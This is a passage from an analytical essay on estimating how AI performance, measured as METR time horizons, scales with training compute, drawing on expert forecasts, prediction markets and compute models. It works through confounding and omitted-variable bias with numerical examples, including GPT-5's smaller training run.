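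The fourth question shows what else panelists expect to differ when compute is higher. A panelist might answer that a company able to afford the largest run would also have the best researchers. That is a good reason to give a higher conditional forecast, but it means that some of this panelist's slope is not due to the extra compute.

Panelists asked about three bands in a row can see that the survey is about compute, and may feel that their answers should rise from band to band. To measure this effect, the organiser could randomly select some panelists to see only one band, and compare their average answers with the curves from panelists who saw all three. This needs a fairly large panel, because someone who expects long horizons in every band would raise the average only for the band they see.

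The wording of the first question matters too. LEAP's early waves described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and later corrected the wording. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, so the expected share of panelists can be far from the probability the forecaster gives to rapid progress.

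### Conditional forecasts that already exist

Several panels have made conditional forecasts about AI, but the conditions have mostly been about what AI systems can do rather than how much compute went into them.

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot on whether AI systems able to do AI research would speed up progress. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, whom METR calls experts, and 10 superforecasters, who had excellent records in forecasting tournaments or on a forecasting platform. They estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029 "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

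Effective compute combines compute with algorithmic progress. To compare an earlier model with a later one, METR asks how much more compute developers would have needed to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the later model used twice the compute and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute grew by a factor of four.

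The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants assumed that by 2027 AI systems would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Assuming a high score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected AI systems to achieve it by 2027.

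As a rough coherence check, a single person who held the superforecasters' two median views could give the month-long capability at most a 44% chance (8/18), since any higher probability would raise the overall chance of acceleration above 8%. The experts' median hardly changed. They may have thought the capability was very likely anyway, or that it revealed little about acceleration. With eight people, individual changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out.

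The pilot touched on compute, but its question was almost the reverse of the one needed to draw a curve, because capability was the condition and effective compute was part of the outcome. Using effective compute instead of training compute on the horizontal axis wouldn't help, because effective compute is inferred from performance, so the two would rise together almost by definition. The participants also considered physical compute separately, and both groups thought it was unlikely to accelerate sharply. They thought improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to accelerate.

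METR treats the results as suggestive only. Participants' written reasons suggest that some of them interpreted the definitions differently, and on several questions their answers differed by orders of magnitude. A panel on compute would probably have similar trouble with a phrase as simple as "the largest training run".

A much larger study came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in March 2026. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts of the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and for the probability of each scenario. According to the institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the sample was 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

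In the slow scenario, AI systems can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, they can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, they surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The instructions to respondents defined the scenarios by capability rather than adoption, and a capability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability.

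Without any condition, the median respondent in every group expected annual economic growth of 2.5%. Under rapid progress, the experts forecast growth of around 4%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall to AI. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%.

Karger and colleagues had both the scenario probabilities and the forecasts for each scenario, so they could work out why the experts disagreed about the long run. The experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI would improve.

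The same calculation would be valuable for compute. Two forecasters might expect Y to be 4.6 and 5.4 overall. They could both expect Y to be 4, 5 and 6 in the three compute bands but disagree about how likely each band is, with one giving them probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% and the other 10%, 40% and 50%. Or they could both give the bands probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% but disagree about Y within each band, with one expecting 3.7, 4.7 and 5.7 and the other 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. Their ordinary forecasts of the time horizon would be the same in both cases. Better information about data centre construction would help settle the first disagreement but not the second.

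The Chicago Fed scenarios alone can't give a slope for AI progress against compute. They are ranked, but the distances between them aren't measured, so nobody can say how much more progress "rapid" represents than "moderate". Developers could also reach the rapid scenario through better algorithms, with much less compute than they would need today.

None of the institute's reports on LEAP Waves 4, 8, 9 and 10 describes a question conditional on compute. In Wave 9, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert forecast that losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI would be $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Wave 10, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, used similar scenarios for health and income. The median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years under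 slow progress and 95 under rapid progress.

These questions start from a given level of AI progress, which is what a compute–performance curve would predict. To connect the two, a panel would have to estimate the probability of each scenario at each level of compute. If moving from the lowest compute band to the highest raised the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 30%, and lowered the chance of slow progress by the same amount, expected cybercrime losses would rise by about 0.2 × $24 billion, or $4.8 billion. This rough calculation treats medians as means and assumes that compute affects cybercrime only through AI capabilities.

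In Wave 8, LEAP asked for the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. The outcome is suitable, but the question did not make the forecasts conditional on compute. LEAP would only have to repeat it for several bands of compute to get a curve.

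### Why two separate forecasts don't give a slope

Wave 4 asked about infrastructure and performance in separate questions. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the total capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres (those with at least 100 megawatts) to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The median forecast for the best score on a difficult set of programming problems was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

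One problem with dividing the expected gain in the score by the expected growth in data-centre capacity is that capacity can grow much more slowly than training compute. The forecast implies that capacity will grow by 0.4 orders of magnitude in six years, whereas training compute would grow by 4.2 at its recent rate. The two can differ because data centres do many things besides train frontier models, and because chips get more efficient. With training compute as the measure, the ratio would be about ten times smaller.

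Even with a better measure of compute, two separate forecasts would still be compatible with almost any relationship between the two quantities. For example, a forecaster might think the largest run is equally likely to use 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP, and that Y is equally likely to be 4 or 6. If they expect the larger run to always go with the longer horizon, the implied slope is 2. If they think the two are unrelated, the slope is 0, and if they expect the larger run to always go with the shorter horizon, it is −2. The two separate forecasts are the same in all three cases.

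An analyst with every panelist's answers could check whether those who expect more compute also expect better performance. But general optimism about AI could easily produce that pattern. Enthusiasts may give high answers to both questions and sceptics low ones, even if no panelist thinks compute makes much difference.

### Putting tournament forecasts into compute models

Analysts can supply the missing relationship with a model. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute did this with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on various risks, worked in teams and exchanged written arguments. They forecast, among other things, how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment, how cheap computation would become, and how much more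 efficient it would become to train image classifiers.

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the answers into a model that Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy had published in 2020. The model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough compute for transformative AI, roughly meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In simplified form, the calculation is

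$$P(\text{affordable by year }t)=P\left(R\le S_t\times H_t\times A_t\right)$$

R is the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods. Nobody knows its value, so Cotra gave it a wide probability distribution based on biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. S is the number of dollars spent on the largest training run, H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and A is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the requirement since 2020.

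The tournament had questions related to S, H and A but none about R. The superforecasters' medians, each from 31 or 32 people, differed greatly from Cotra's figures.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
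| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Multiplying cost by FLOP per dollar gives a largest run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the superforecasters and 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP for Cotra. The price and spending rates together imply that the compute of the largest run would then double about every 2.8 years on the superforecasters' figures and every 1.25 years on Cotra's.

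Cotra's model, run with her own inputs, gave a 46% chance that enough compute would be affordable by 2050. With the superforecasters' medians as inputs, it gave about 20% by 2050 and 35% by 2070. Yet in a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at only 3.75%.

The gap was even wider with Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 model that estimates the required compute by extrapolating scaling laws. With its default inputs, the model gave a 76% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that it gave 53% with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts' inputs. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts gave 16%.

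Spending growth was the largest source of the difference between Epoch AI's result and the superforecasters', followed closely by algorithmic progress. Epoch AI assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' answers implied 6% to 11%. Hadshar converts the superforecasters' answers on algorithmic progress to between 0.09 and 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, compared with Epoch AI's 0.21 to 0.65. The same answers implied faster progress than Cotra assumed, so how optimistic the superforecasters seem about algorithms depends on the model they are compared with.

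### What the gap between 53% and 3.75% can tell us

The gap shows that the superforecasters' answers on spending and efficiency, combined with Epoch AI's assumptions about required compute, imply a different forecast of transformative AI from their own. It doesn't show which of these inputs they would change. Their comments during the tournament suggest that they wouldn't have accepted the models' assumptions, so neither 35% nor 53% represents what they believed.

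The forecasters might think that transformative AI needs far more compute than the models assume, or that compute isn't enough. If they accepted Cotra's estimate of when enough compute would be affordable, their direct answer would imply only about an 11% chance (3.75/35) that transformative AI follows by 2070. If they accepted the Direct Approach's estimate, the chance would be about 7%. But they could just as well reject the estimate of required compute and think that transformative AI would follow quickly once developers had enough. These two views imply very different curves, and the tournament data can't distinguish between them.

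Part of the gap comes from how the outcome was defined. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows more than 15% above its previous peak. The median superforecaster gave artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined mainly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Some forecasters evidently expected very capable AI without such extreme growth, but 13% is still far below 53%.

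The inputs didn't match the models exactly either. The efficiency question was about image classification, which may improve faster than training for general AI, and the price question used the retail price of a chip, although large companies get discounts. Differences in who answered had almost no effect on the results. Using only the superforecasters who completed the final survey left the result from Cotra's model at 35% and moved the Direct Approach result from 53% to 54%.

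The direct answers may not reflect the panel's true opinion either. The experts' median probability of growth above 15% was 16% by 2070 but only 10% by 2100. One person could not consistently hold both views, because the second period includes the first. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 3.75% to 3%. They had underestimated AI before, giving an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that later occurred on four AI benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament review.

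Asking each forecaster for their own distribution of R would have narrowed the possibilities considerably. An analyst could then calculate the probability each person's views imply, show it to them beside their direct answer, and ask them to explain the difference.

### Prices that move together

Daily changes in market prices can provide evidence of whether traders link compute to performance, even when no exchange lists a conditional contract. If the price of a contract on a large training run and the price of a contract on performance tend to rise and fall together, traders may see a link between the two.

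In a classic example from the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Wolfers and Zitzewitz tracked a contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power by a set date, and treated its price as a measure of the probability of war. When that probability rose by 10 points, oil rose by about $1 a barrel and the S&P 500 fell by about 1.5%. Multiplying by ten suggests that traders expected war to raise oil prices by about $10 a barrel and lower US share prices by about 15%, compared with no war. Prices for later delivery of oil moved less, which suggests that traders expected the effect on oil to fade quickly.

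The calculation is the one behind the Platner example, repeated over many days. Let B be the condition and Y the outcome. If news changes the probability of B but not what traders expect in either case, then

$$\Delta E[Y]=\Delta P(B)\times\left(E[Y\mid B]-E[Y\mid\text{not }B]\right)$$

In the three-band market, let B be the event that the largest run uses at least 10^27 FLOP, which has a 70% chance. Expected Y is 5.29 if B happens and 4 if it doesn't, or 4.90 overall. If a power company announces that it can connect a large data centre sooner than planned, the chance of B might rise to 80%. The price of a contract paying Y should then rise to 5.03. Dividing this increase of 0.13 by the 0.10 rise in the probability of B gives the difference in expected Y between the two cases, about 1.3 doublings. The average run above the threshold is also about 1.3 orders of magnitude larger than the average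 run below it, so the slope is 1, as before.

This works only if the news is about compute alone. A laboratory might instead announce a training method that raises expected Y by 0.2 whatever the size of the largest run, and the announcement might attract enough investment to raise the chance of B by the same 10 points. The price of Y would then rise by about 0.33 instead of 0.13. An analyst who attributed the whole rise to compute would estimate a difference of 3.3 doublings, more than twice what traders believe. A discovery that lets developers match existing models with less compute could push the performance contract up and the compute contract down.

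The Iraq estimates depend on a similar assumption. Reports of a new terrorist threat, for instance, could have made war seem more likely while also hurting share prices directly. But over a few months, much of the news that moved the Saddam contract was about whether there would be a war, such as news of weapons inspections and United Nations votes. News about AI is rarely so specific to a single question.

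Analysts can now search thousands of listed contracts for possible links. Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu, in *Semantic Trading* (2025), used a language model to group Polymarket contracts by topic and to predict which pairs would resolve the same way or in opposite ways. A similar tool could find contracts on compute and performance that may be related. It can't estimate how much performance changes with compute, because two contracts can both resolve "Yes" for unrelated reasons.

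A strong correlation between the prices of existing contracts on chip rents and on model leaderboards could be misleading. If a company releases an impressive model, traders will pay more for contracts on high leaderboard scores, and chip rents will rise as customers rush to use the model. Better performance would have increased the demand for compute, but a regression of leaderboard prices on chip rents would make it look as if compute had improved performance.

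## How shared trends distort the implied slope

An investor or regulator may be wrong to treat an implied slope (the change in expected performance per tenfold increase in training compute) as the effect of compute, even when every forecaster is honest and well informed. A forecaster who assumes that compute will be high also has reason to assume other things that affect performance, such as plentiful money and good research.

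### Prices that differ when the effect is zero

In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, Anders Huitfeldt uses a hypothetical 2016 presidential election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush to illustrate the problem. Voters fear a nuclear attack by North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, and open a prediction market to find out whether the choice of president affects the risk. Everyone knows that the world is in one of seven equally likely states, and that in each state the risk is the same whoever wins.

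| State | Does Kim stay in power? | Winner | Nuclear attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Clinton | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Clinton | No |
| 3 | Yes | Bush | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Bush | No |
| 5 | No | Clinton | No |
| 6 | No | Bush | No |
| 7 | No | Bush | No |

An attack occurs in two of the seven states, and every trader knows that the choice of candidate makes no difference to the risk. If somebody could pick the winner and leave everything else alone, the risk would therefore be 2/7, or about 29%, with either candidate. But Clinton wins in three states, one of which has an attack, so the probability of an attack given a Clinton win is 1/3. For Bush it is 1/4, which makes him look safer in the market. The gap arises because Kim's hold on power is a confounder. Clinton wins in half of the states where Kim stays in power and in only a third of those where Kim falls.

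A reader asked whether adding refunds to the joint contracts in Huitfeldt's market would solve the problem, but it would not. Suppose a contract pays $1 if there is an attack, and buyers get their money back if Clinton loses. A trader who buys it for q dollars gains 1 − q in state 1, loses q in states 2 and 5, and breaks even in the other four. The expected gain is (1 − 3q)/7, which is zero at q = 1/3. At a price of 2/7, the figure a voter needs, a buyer would expect to make about 2 cents. Selling the matching contract on Bush at 2/7 would earn another 2 cents on average. Even traders who know that the election has no effect on the risk would therefore push the Clinton price above 2/7 and the Bush price below it.

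Another reader objected that the gap disappears if Kim's fate is settled before the election, because the risk would then be 1/2 with either candidate if he is still in power and zero if he isn't. Huitfeldt replied that people trade earlier, while they are still unsure about Kim. The same applies to compute. Traders may know a lot about the methods a very large run will use by the time a developer starts it, but an investor needs the price before committing the money.

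Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, adds a case in which the outcome causes the condition. Suppose a climate treaty would have no effect on carbon emissions, but rising emissions would frighten voters into demanding it. Learning that the treaty became law would then be evidence that emissions had gone up. If traders bet on whether emissions will rise over ten years if the treaty becomes law, with refunds if it doesn't, the price might therefore imply a 90% chance, even though the chance without a treaty is lower and the treaty does not raise emissions.

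An actual play-money market from 2022 is harder to interpret. Traders put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. The overall chance was 6%, and the chance of a declaration was 5%. Dynomight calculates that the chance without a declaration was (0.06 − 0.05 × 0.18)/0.95, or 5.4%. Two explanations for this threefold difference would produce the same prices. One is that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes and escalation, which Dynomight thinks is probably right. The other is that a declaration would reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might take other dangerous steps.

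### Dividing one trend by another

With compute, the easiest mistake is to compare dates. Epoch AI puts the growth of frontier training compute at about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Globaia, a website that charts METR's measurements, gives a doubling time of 129 days for the time horizon since 2023, which is a little over four months. Rounded to four months, that is three doublings a year. Fivefold growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so dividing one rate by the other gives

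$$\frac{3\text{ doublings a year}}{0.7\text{ orders of magnitude a year}}\approx 4.3\text{ doublings per tenfold increase in compute}$$

If this were the effect of compute, a run ten times as large would produce a model with a time horizon about 20 times as long. An analyst could get the same number from a forecasting platform without using past data, by taking the median forecasts of compute and time horizon for two future years and dividing the change in time horizon by the change in compute.

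Both rates are uncertain. The ratio would be 5.0 with fourfold growth in compute and 3.9 with sixfold growth. The choice of period matters more. Whitfill and colleagues use a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would lower the ratio to about 2.5. Individual time horizons are also imprecise. METR (2026) describes error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. If the time horizon of the last model in a three-year trend were off by a factor of two, the ratio could be between 3.8 and 4.8.

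The main problem, which perfect measurements would not fix, is that the calculation attributes to compute the gains from everything else that improved over the same period. The same arithmetic can be applied to any quantity that grows. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. Dividing three doublings a year by 0.17 gives about 17 doublings for each tenfold improvement in performance per dollar, which would make time horizons more than 100,000 times as long, an increase nobody would forecast from cheaper chips alone.

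Estimates with methods held fixed are far lower than 4.3. Whitfill and colleagues found a slope of about 0.45 on a log-log scale within two families of models, or 1.5 doublings per tenfold increase in compute. If that figure holds for frontier systems, about two thirds of the 4.3 comes from something other than compute. Better algorithms could account for that part, but only if they cut the compute needed for the same result about 20-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold annual cut, based on slower growth in time horizons, but their 95% interval, from about 2-fold to 37-fold, is too wide to rule out 20-fold. The two families may also be a poor guide to frontier models, which developers now train differently.

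The ratio can also change when the value of compute has not. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning have gained 6. Given the same growth in compute, the first rate implies 20 points per tenfold increase in compute and the second about 9. Taken literally, this difference would mean that each arithmetic operation had become more than twice as useful.

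The causes are hard to separate, even in hindsight. Epoch AI points out that developers made several related changes within the same few months. They used more compute to run their models, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers), and had models write out their reasoning. Three of the four performance measures in its analysis show an acceleration around that time. A forecaster predicting performance in 2028 has to guess how many such changes are still to come, and that guess goes into the ratio along with the compute forecast.

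### Comparing scenarios at one date

Fixing a single date avoids the across-date problem, but traders may still expect better algorithms in the scenarios with more compute. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the longest time horizon, c the base-10 logarithm of the compute in the largest run, and a the state of algorithms at that date, also on a logarithmic scale. Suppose

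$$y=\beta c+\gamma a+\varepsilon$$

Here β is the effect of a tenfold increase in compute with algorithms held fixed (it has nothing to do with the data exponent in the Chinchilla formula), γ is the effect of a one-unit improvement in algorithms, and ε stands for everything else. The best straight line through the traders' joint forecast has a slope of Cov(y, c)/Var(c). Substituting the model for y gives

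$$\text{implied slope}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\beta c+\gamma a+\varepsilon,\;c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}=\beta+\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

as long as ε is unrelated to compute. Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. The fraction in it is itself a slope. It measures how much better traders expect algorithms to be in a scenario with ten times the compute.

In the three-band example, the implied slope was one doubling of the time horizon per tenfold increase in compute. Suppose traders expect each tenfold increase to come with algorithmic gains worth 0.4 doublings. Compute alone then adds only 0.6 doublings, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 1.5 times as long instead of twice.

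The error grows with the difference in compute. Expected y was 6 in the top band and 4 in the bottom one, or 64 hours and 16 hours. A cap that moved the largest run from the top band to the bottom would cut the horizon by only 1.2 doublings, to about 28 hours, because it wouldn't take away the better algorithms that traders expect in the top-band scenario. A regulator who compared the two expected values might conclude that the cap would cut the horizon to 16 hours.

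If algorithms multiply compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, so γ equals β. To produce a bias of 0.4 when the effect is 0.6, traders would have to expect algorithms to be 10^(0.4/0.6), or about 4.6, times more efficient in a scenario with ten times the compute at the same date. That difference seems large for a date one or two years away. It is more plausible for a date ten years away, when one scenario might include a decade of heavy investment and the other a long slump.

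The bias term also equals γ × ρ × sd(a)/sd(c), where ρ is the correlation between algorithms and compute and sd is the standard deviation. For a given correlation, the bias is larger when traders are unsure about algorithms and fairly sure about compute. Public data on planned data centres could therefore make forecasts of compute more precise but move the implied slope further from the causal effect, unless the data also weakened the correlation.

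Huitfeldt suggests testing any method of measuring effects by assuming that the true effect is zero and checking whether the method gives zero. Setting β to zero in the example leaves a slope of 0.4, so the market fails his test. The across-date calculation also fails, because when algorithms and compute both grow steadily, the fraction in the bias term is the ratio of their growth rates, which is positive even if the two are unrelated.

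### Investment, promising results and substitutes for compute

An investment boom will usually make the implied slope too steep, because developers spend new money on researchers and data as well as chips. According to Epoch AI, rapid growth in revenue and funding has let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their compute faster than total world compute has grown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A trader who learns that the largest run is in the top band should infer that money was plentiful and that the developer therefore probably had a bigger research staff too.

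Some of the figures Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI imply that a lasting doubling of research staff would eventually make algorithms about 1.6 times as efficient. With 1.5 doublings of the time horizon per tenfold gain in efficiency, that adds about 0.3 doublings. If traders expect a developer with ten times the compute to have twice the staff as well, the slope will be too high by roughly that amount. The error will be larger if they also expect it to have better data.

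Promising early results also tend to steepen the implied slope, because developers usually test a training recipe on small models and pay for a large run only if the tests go well. Suppose a new recipe has a 50% chance of being good, a good recipe adds one doubling to the time horizon at any scale, and ten times the compute adds 0.6 doublings whether or not the recipe is good. The developer makes the larger run 80% of the time if the recipe is good and 20% of the time if it isn't. A trader should then put the chance of a good recipe at 80% if the larger run goes ahead and 20% if it doesn't. Expected performance differs between the two cases by 0.6 doublings from compute and 0.6 from the recipe, so the implied slope is 1.2 doublings per tenfold increase in compute, twice the true effect.

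Dynomight describes a more extreme version. The blogger Scott Alexander had suggested letting banned commenters write a justification, with a market on whether he would reinstate them if he read it. Suppose he has an assistant who forwards only the justifications with at least an 80% chance of success. Bets count only if Alexander reads the justification, so the market should price even a terrible one at 80% or more. The price on a very large training run could be inflated in the same way if traders know that developers cancel unpromising runs.

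A developer may also choose a larger run because it expects high returns to compute. Suppose ten times the compute would add either 0.4 or 0.8 doublings, with equal probability, and the developer learns which from small tests. If it makes the larger run only when the answer is 0.8, the conditional prices will differ by 0.8. That is a true effect of compute for the runs that go ahead, and a shareholder who trusts the developer's judgment might want this number. A government considering paying for the larger run regardless of the tests should expect the average, 0.6.

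Measuring performance some months after the compute deadline rules out only the simplest kind of reverse causation, in which the measured result leads to the larger run. Dynomight illustrates this with bets on a company's share price two years after it fires its chief executive. The later price can't have caused the firing. But if a billionaire who hates the executive has bought the company and may wreck it out of spite, the firing still suggests a lower share price, however incompetent the executive was. For AI, a successful small test in March can lead to both a large run in June and a high score in December.

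Better methods can also replace compute, which makes the slope too shallow or even negative. The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it, yet did better on many useful tasks, including coding. Earlier generations had grown by about two orders of magnitude each. Had GPT-5 continued that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its initial training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

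Epoch AI's explanation is about post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training. Until recently, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on initial training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found reasoning techniques that made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the initial training compute. In its illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million for initial training and $2 million for post-training could now cost $20 million for initial training and the same $2 million for post-training.

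OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because it faced pressure from rivals and because post-training a larger model takes more experiments and more specialised data. So OpenAI focused on a smaller model, GPT-5. A larger GPT-5 would probably have been better still, with the same techniques and enough time to apply them well, but a naive comparison of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would suggest that more training compute makes models worse.

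In the formula, a discovery like this makes Cov(a, c) negative. If traders expected each tenfold increase in compute to come with algorithms that are worse by 0.4 doublings, a compute effect of 1.4 would produce an implied slope of only 1. Epoch AI expected the negative relationship to be temporary, because developers were scaling up post-training so fast that within about a year it would take up much of the training budget, and further progress would again need larger runs. For a deadline several years away, I think investment and promising results will more likely dominate, so the implied slope is probably too steep. For a deadline a few months after a major discovery, it could easily be too shallow.

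Whether GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 also depends on which compute one counts. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did. If a larger model generates training data for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

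The largest training run also does not necessarily produce the best model. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. At 129 days per doubling, time horizons would double about seven times in that period. If compute only tripled, the across-date calculation gives about 15 doublings per tenfold increase in compute, instead of 4.3.

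### When better algorithms are an effect of compute

Removing the contribution of algorithms is right only if the question is about compute with algorithms held fixed. If a laboratory expands its whole supply of compute, the better algorithms it finds through extra experiments are part of the benefit.

To separate the two kinds of improvement, write a = δc + u, where δ is the improvement in algorithms that a tenfold increase in compute brings about and u is whatever improves them for other reasons. The formula for the implied slope becomes

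$$\text{implied slope}=(\beta+\gamma\delta)+\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

The part in brackets is the full effect of compute, and only the last term is bias. Suppose that of the 0.4 doublings in the example, 0.3 come from experiments that the extra compute made possible and 0.1 from researchers hired during an investment boom. The full effect of compute is then 0.9 doublings, and the effect with algorithms fixed is still 0.6. Removing all 0.4 would understate what a larger research programme achieves, and removing none would overstate it slightly.

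Dynomight's general rule for this kind of adjustment is to control for variables that influence both the condition and the outcome, but not for variables that the condition influences. The rule is hard to apply to algorithms because they belong in both groups. Last year's discoveries influence the size of the training runs developers attempt this year, and this year's compute influences next year's discoveries.

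A single training run can't have produced the algorithms it uses, since its developer needed them before starting. In a market on one run, most of the algorithmic gains that traders associate with a larger run must therefore come from earlier experiments, money or talent. The relevant effect of enlarging that run alone is 0.6. But the size of the largest run is also evidence of the developer's total compute in the preceding years. If the question is about that total, much of the same gain counts as an effect of compute.

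### A model of what happens when compute slows down

Whitfill and colleagues have worked out the case in which algorithmic progress comes entirely from compute. Their model starts from the equation for the time horizon introduced earlier, Y = F(AC), where A multiplies training compute C. They then assume that the multiplier improves at a rate of

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\mu}E^{\lambda}$$

E is the compute a developer uses for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much more progress extra experiments bring, and μ (written β in their paper) measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as algorithms improve. The equation has no term for researchers.

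Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ/A^μ. If experimental compute grows steadily, A catches up until this ratio stops changing, which happens when A grows λ/μ times as fast as E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that the adjustment takes only months at current growth rates. If s is the percentage change in the time horizon for each 1% change in effective compute, and training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

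$$\text{growth of }Y=s\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)g$$

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of time horizons, provided s stays constant. Within the model, s must have been constant so far, because time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates since 2019. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families provide a separate test. One shared slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons within each combination of model family and benchmark, and about 95% after an adjustment for how each model divided its compute between size and data. The returns to compute seemed to level off slightly at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

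Their forecasting rule multiplies future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. This repeats the across-date calculation with total research compute in place of training compute, but they give an argument for treating the ratio as causal. If experiments drive algorithmic progress, then that progress is an effect of compute and should be counted as one. For OpenAI the past ratio is close to one, so the rule gives about 3.3 horizon doublings for each lasting tenfold increase in research compute, more than twice the 1.5 with algorithms held fixed.

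The past data can't confirm that argument, because two steady trends fit many explanations. Suppose instead that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, and that training compute grows fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute then provides 56% of the growth in effective compute, so halving its growth would slow the growth of time horizons by 28% rather than 50%. Using the ends of the interval for algorithmic progress gives a slowdown between 15% and 35%. The data can't distinguish the two assumptions until growth in compute changes.

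Whitfill and colleagues also consider the case where researchers matter as well as compute. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45%. The reduction stays close to 50% partly because OpenAI's compute has grown much faster than its staff. If a fall in investment slowed hiring and chip purchases equally, the reduction would be the full 50%.

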